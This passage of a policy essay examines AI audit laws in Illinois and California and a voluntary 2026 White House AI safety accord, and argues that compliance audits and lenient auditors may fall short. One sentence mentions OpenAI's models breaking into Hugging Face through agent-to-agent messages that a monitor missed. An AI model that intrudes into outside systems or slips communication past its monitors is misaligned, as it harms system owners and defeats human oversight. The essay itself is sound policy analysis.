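These laws may matter more as preparation for later ones. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that more rules were likely to follow.

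### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure staff fix any problems.

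The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on outside review, under which an external auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is stricter than checking paperwork, because a documented monitor may fail in use. But the company decides what each control is intended to do. If it built a monitor to catch attacks on outside systems, the monitor could pass the audit even though it didn't check messages between agents, like those that helped OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face.

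The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They also accepted that turning the promises into law might eventually make sense.

For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Nobody could use the accord to force a signatory to hire an auditor. Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of parts of its own Act, but only if that rule requires independent audits, so a voluntary accord presumably doesn't qualify.

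Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended". That confidence is reasonable if the companies keep the commitments and publish what the auditors find. The signatures are weak evidence, since a company with poor controls could have signed as easily as one with good ones.

### Following a policy and being safe

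Most of these audits check whether a company did what it promised, or whether its controls work. Deciding whether a model is safe enough also requires judging which dangers matter, whether the tests would have found them, and how much risk is tolerable.

An outsider can still learn a lot from a compliance audit if the policy is good. Suppose a developer that follows its policy is as reliable as the strict approver described earlier, and one that ignores its policy is only as reliable as the lenient one. An outsider who thinks the two cases equally likely, and is 90% confident that a model is safe, should become about 95.5% confident when the developer approves it. If a trustworthy auditor confirms that the developer followed the policy, her confidence should rise to 98.8%. But if the policy is so weak that a developer following it is no more reliable than the lenient approver, she should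 be only 92.6% confident after the same approval and audit.

Someone therefore also has to judge the policy itself. SaferAI's low ratings in 2025 suggest that many developers' policies were weak, and an auditor who only checks compliance has no duty to point this out.

Lawmakers have some good reasons to prefer compliance audits. An auditor can compare a written promise with logs and meeting minutes, and two competent auditors will usually agree on whether a company ran a test, but they may disagree widely about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. If a state required a certificate of safety, certifiers might confidently vouch for models based on poor measurements. Compliance audits also discourage companies from publishing strict policies and then ignoring them, though they may lead companies to promise less.

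The bigger danger is that a developer could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent safety audit, and a customer might conclude that an expert had found the model safe. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an announcement that invited this mistake might break the law there, though the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. California requires its agency to state publicly that its audit criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

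### Will developers choose lenient auditors?

A company that is legally required to buy an audit it doesn't want has a reason to look for a cheap and lenient auditor. Auditors who find many faults may then lose business to those who find few. Gujarat's lenient pollution audits were also required by law.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection at a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The objection has some merit, although the Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits. The enacted law requires auditors to be competent and to follow recognised standards where these exist, but it does not make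 them pass a test before they register.

The safeguards in Illinois and California are weaker than those in the Gujarat trial that made auditors more honest.

| | Gujarat trial | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | No | No | Not for designated organisations |
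| Does anyone routinely repeat the auditor's checks? | Yes, for a sample | No | No |
| What happens to an inaccurate auditor | Lower pay in the second year | Nothing under the Act | Possible removal from the registry |
| Who must receive the report | The regulator | The public and the state, with redactions | The client |

Both states try to stop developers from paying for a particular result. Illinois also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But an auditor can go easy on a client to be hired again, as Gujarat's auditors may have done. The Illinois Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer or require the developer to explain why it changed auditors.

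Illinois requires audits but has no regulator for the auditors. California will regulate auditors, but developers there don't have to use them. The EU requires a notified body to assess some systems, and national authorities monitor these bodies and can withdraw their authorisation. This makes a careless approval riskier for the body, even though the provider pays it.

Publication is the most useful safeguard in Illinois. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. After a few years, journalists and researchers could compare auditors and notice if one never found a serious deviation. They couldn't tell from this alone whether that auditor was lenient or had careful clients, and redactions could hide the details they would need to find out.

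The risk of lenient auditors is a reason to improve compulsory audits, but not necessarily to abandon them. If audits are voluntary, a developer can still choose a lenient auditor or refuse to be audited. Anthropic volunteered for METR's reviews, but the Illinois law will also cover large developers that would never have agreed to such reviews.

Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat trial by having a public body assign the auditors and pay other experts to repeat part of the auditors' work. The legislature would have to change the law first, but the state would have a way to collect the money, since it will already be charging large developers a share of the cost of running the Act.
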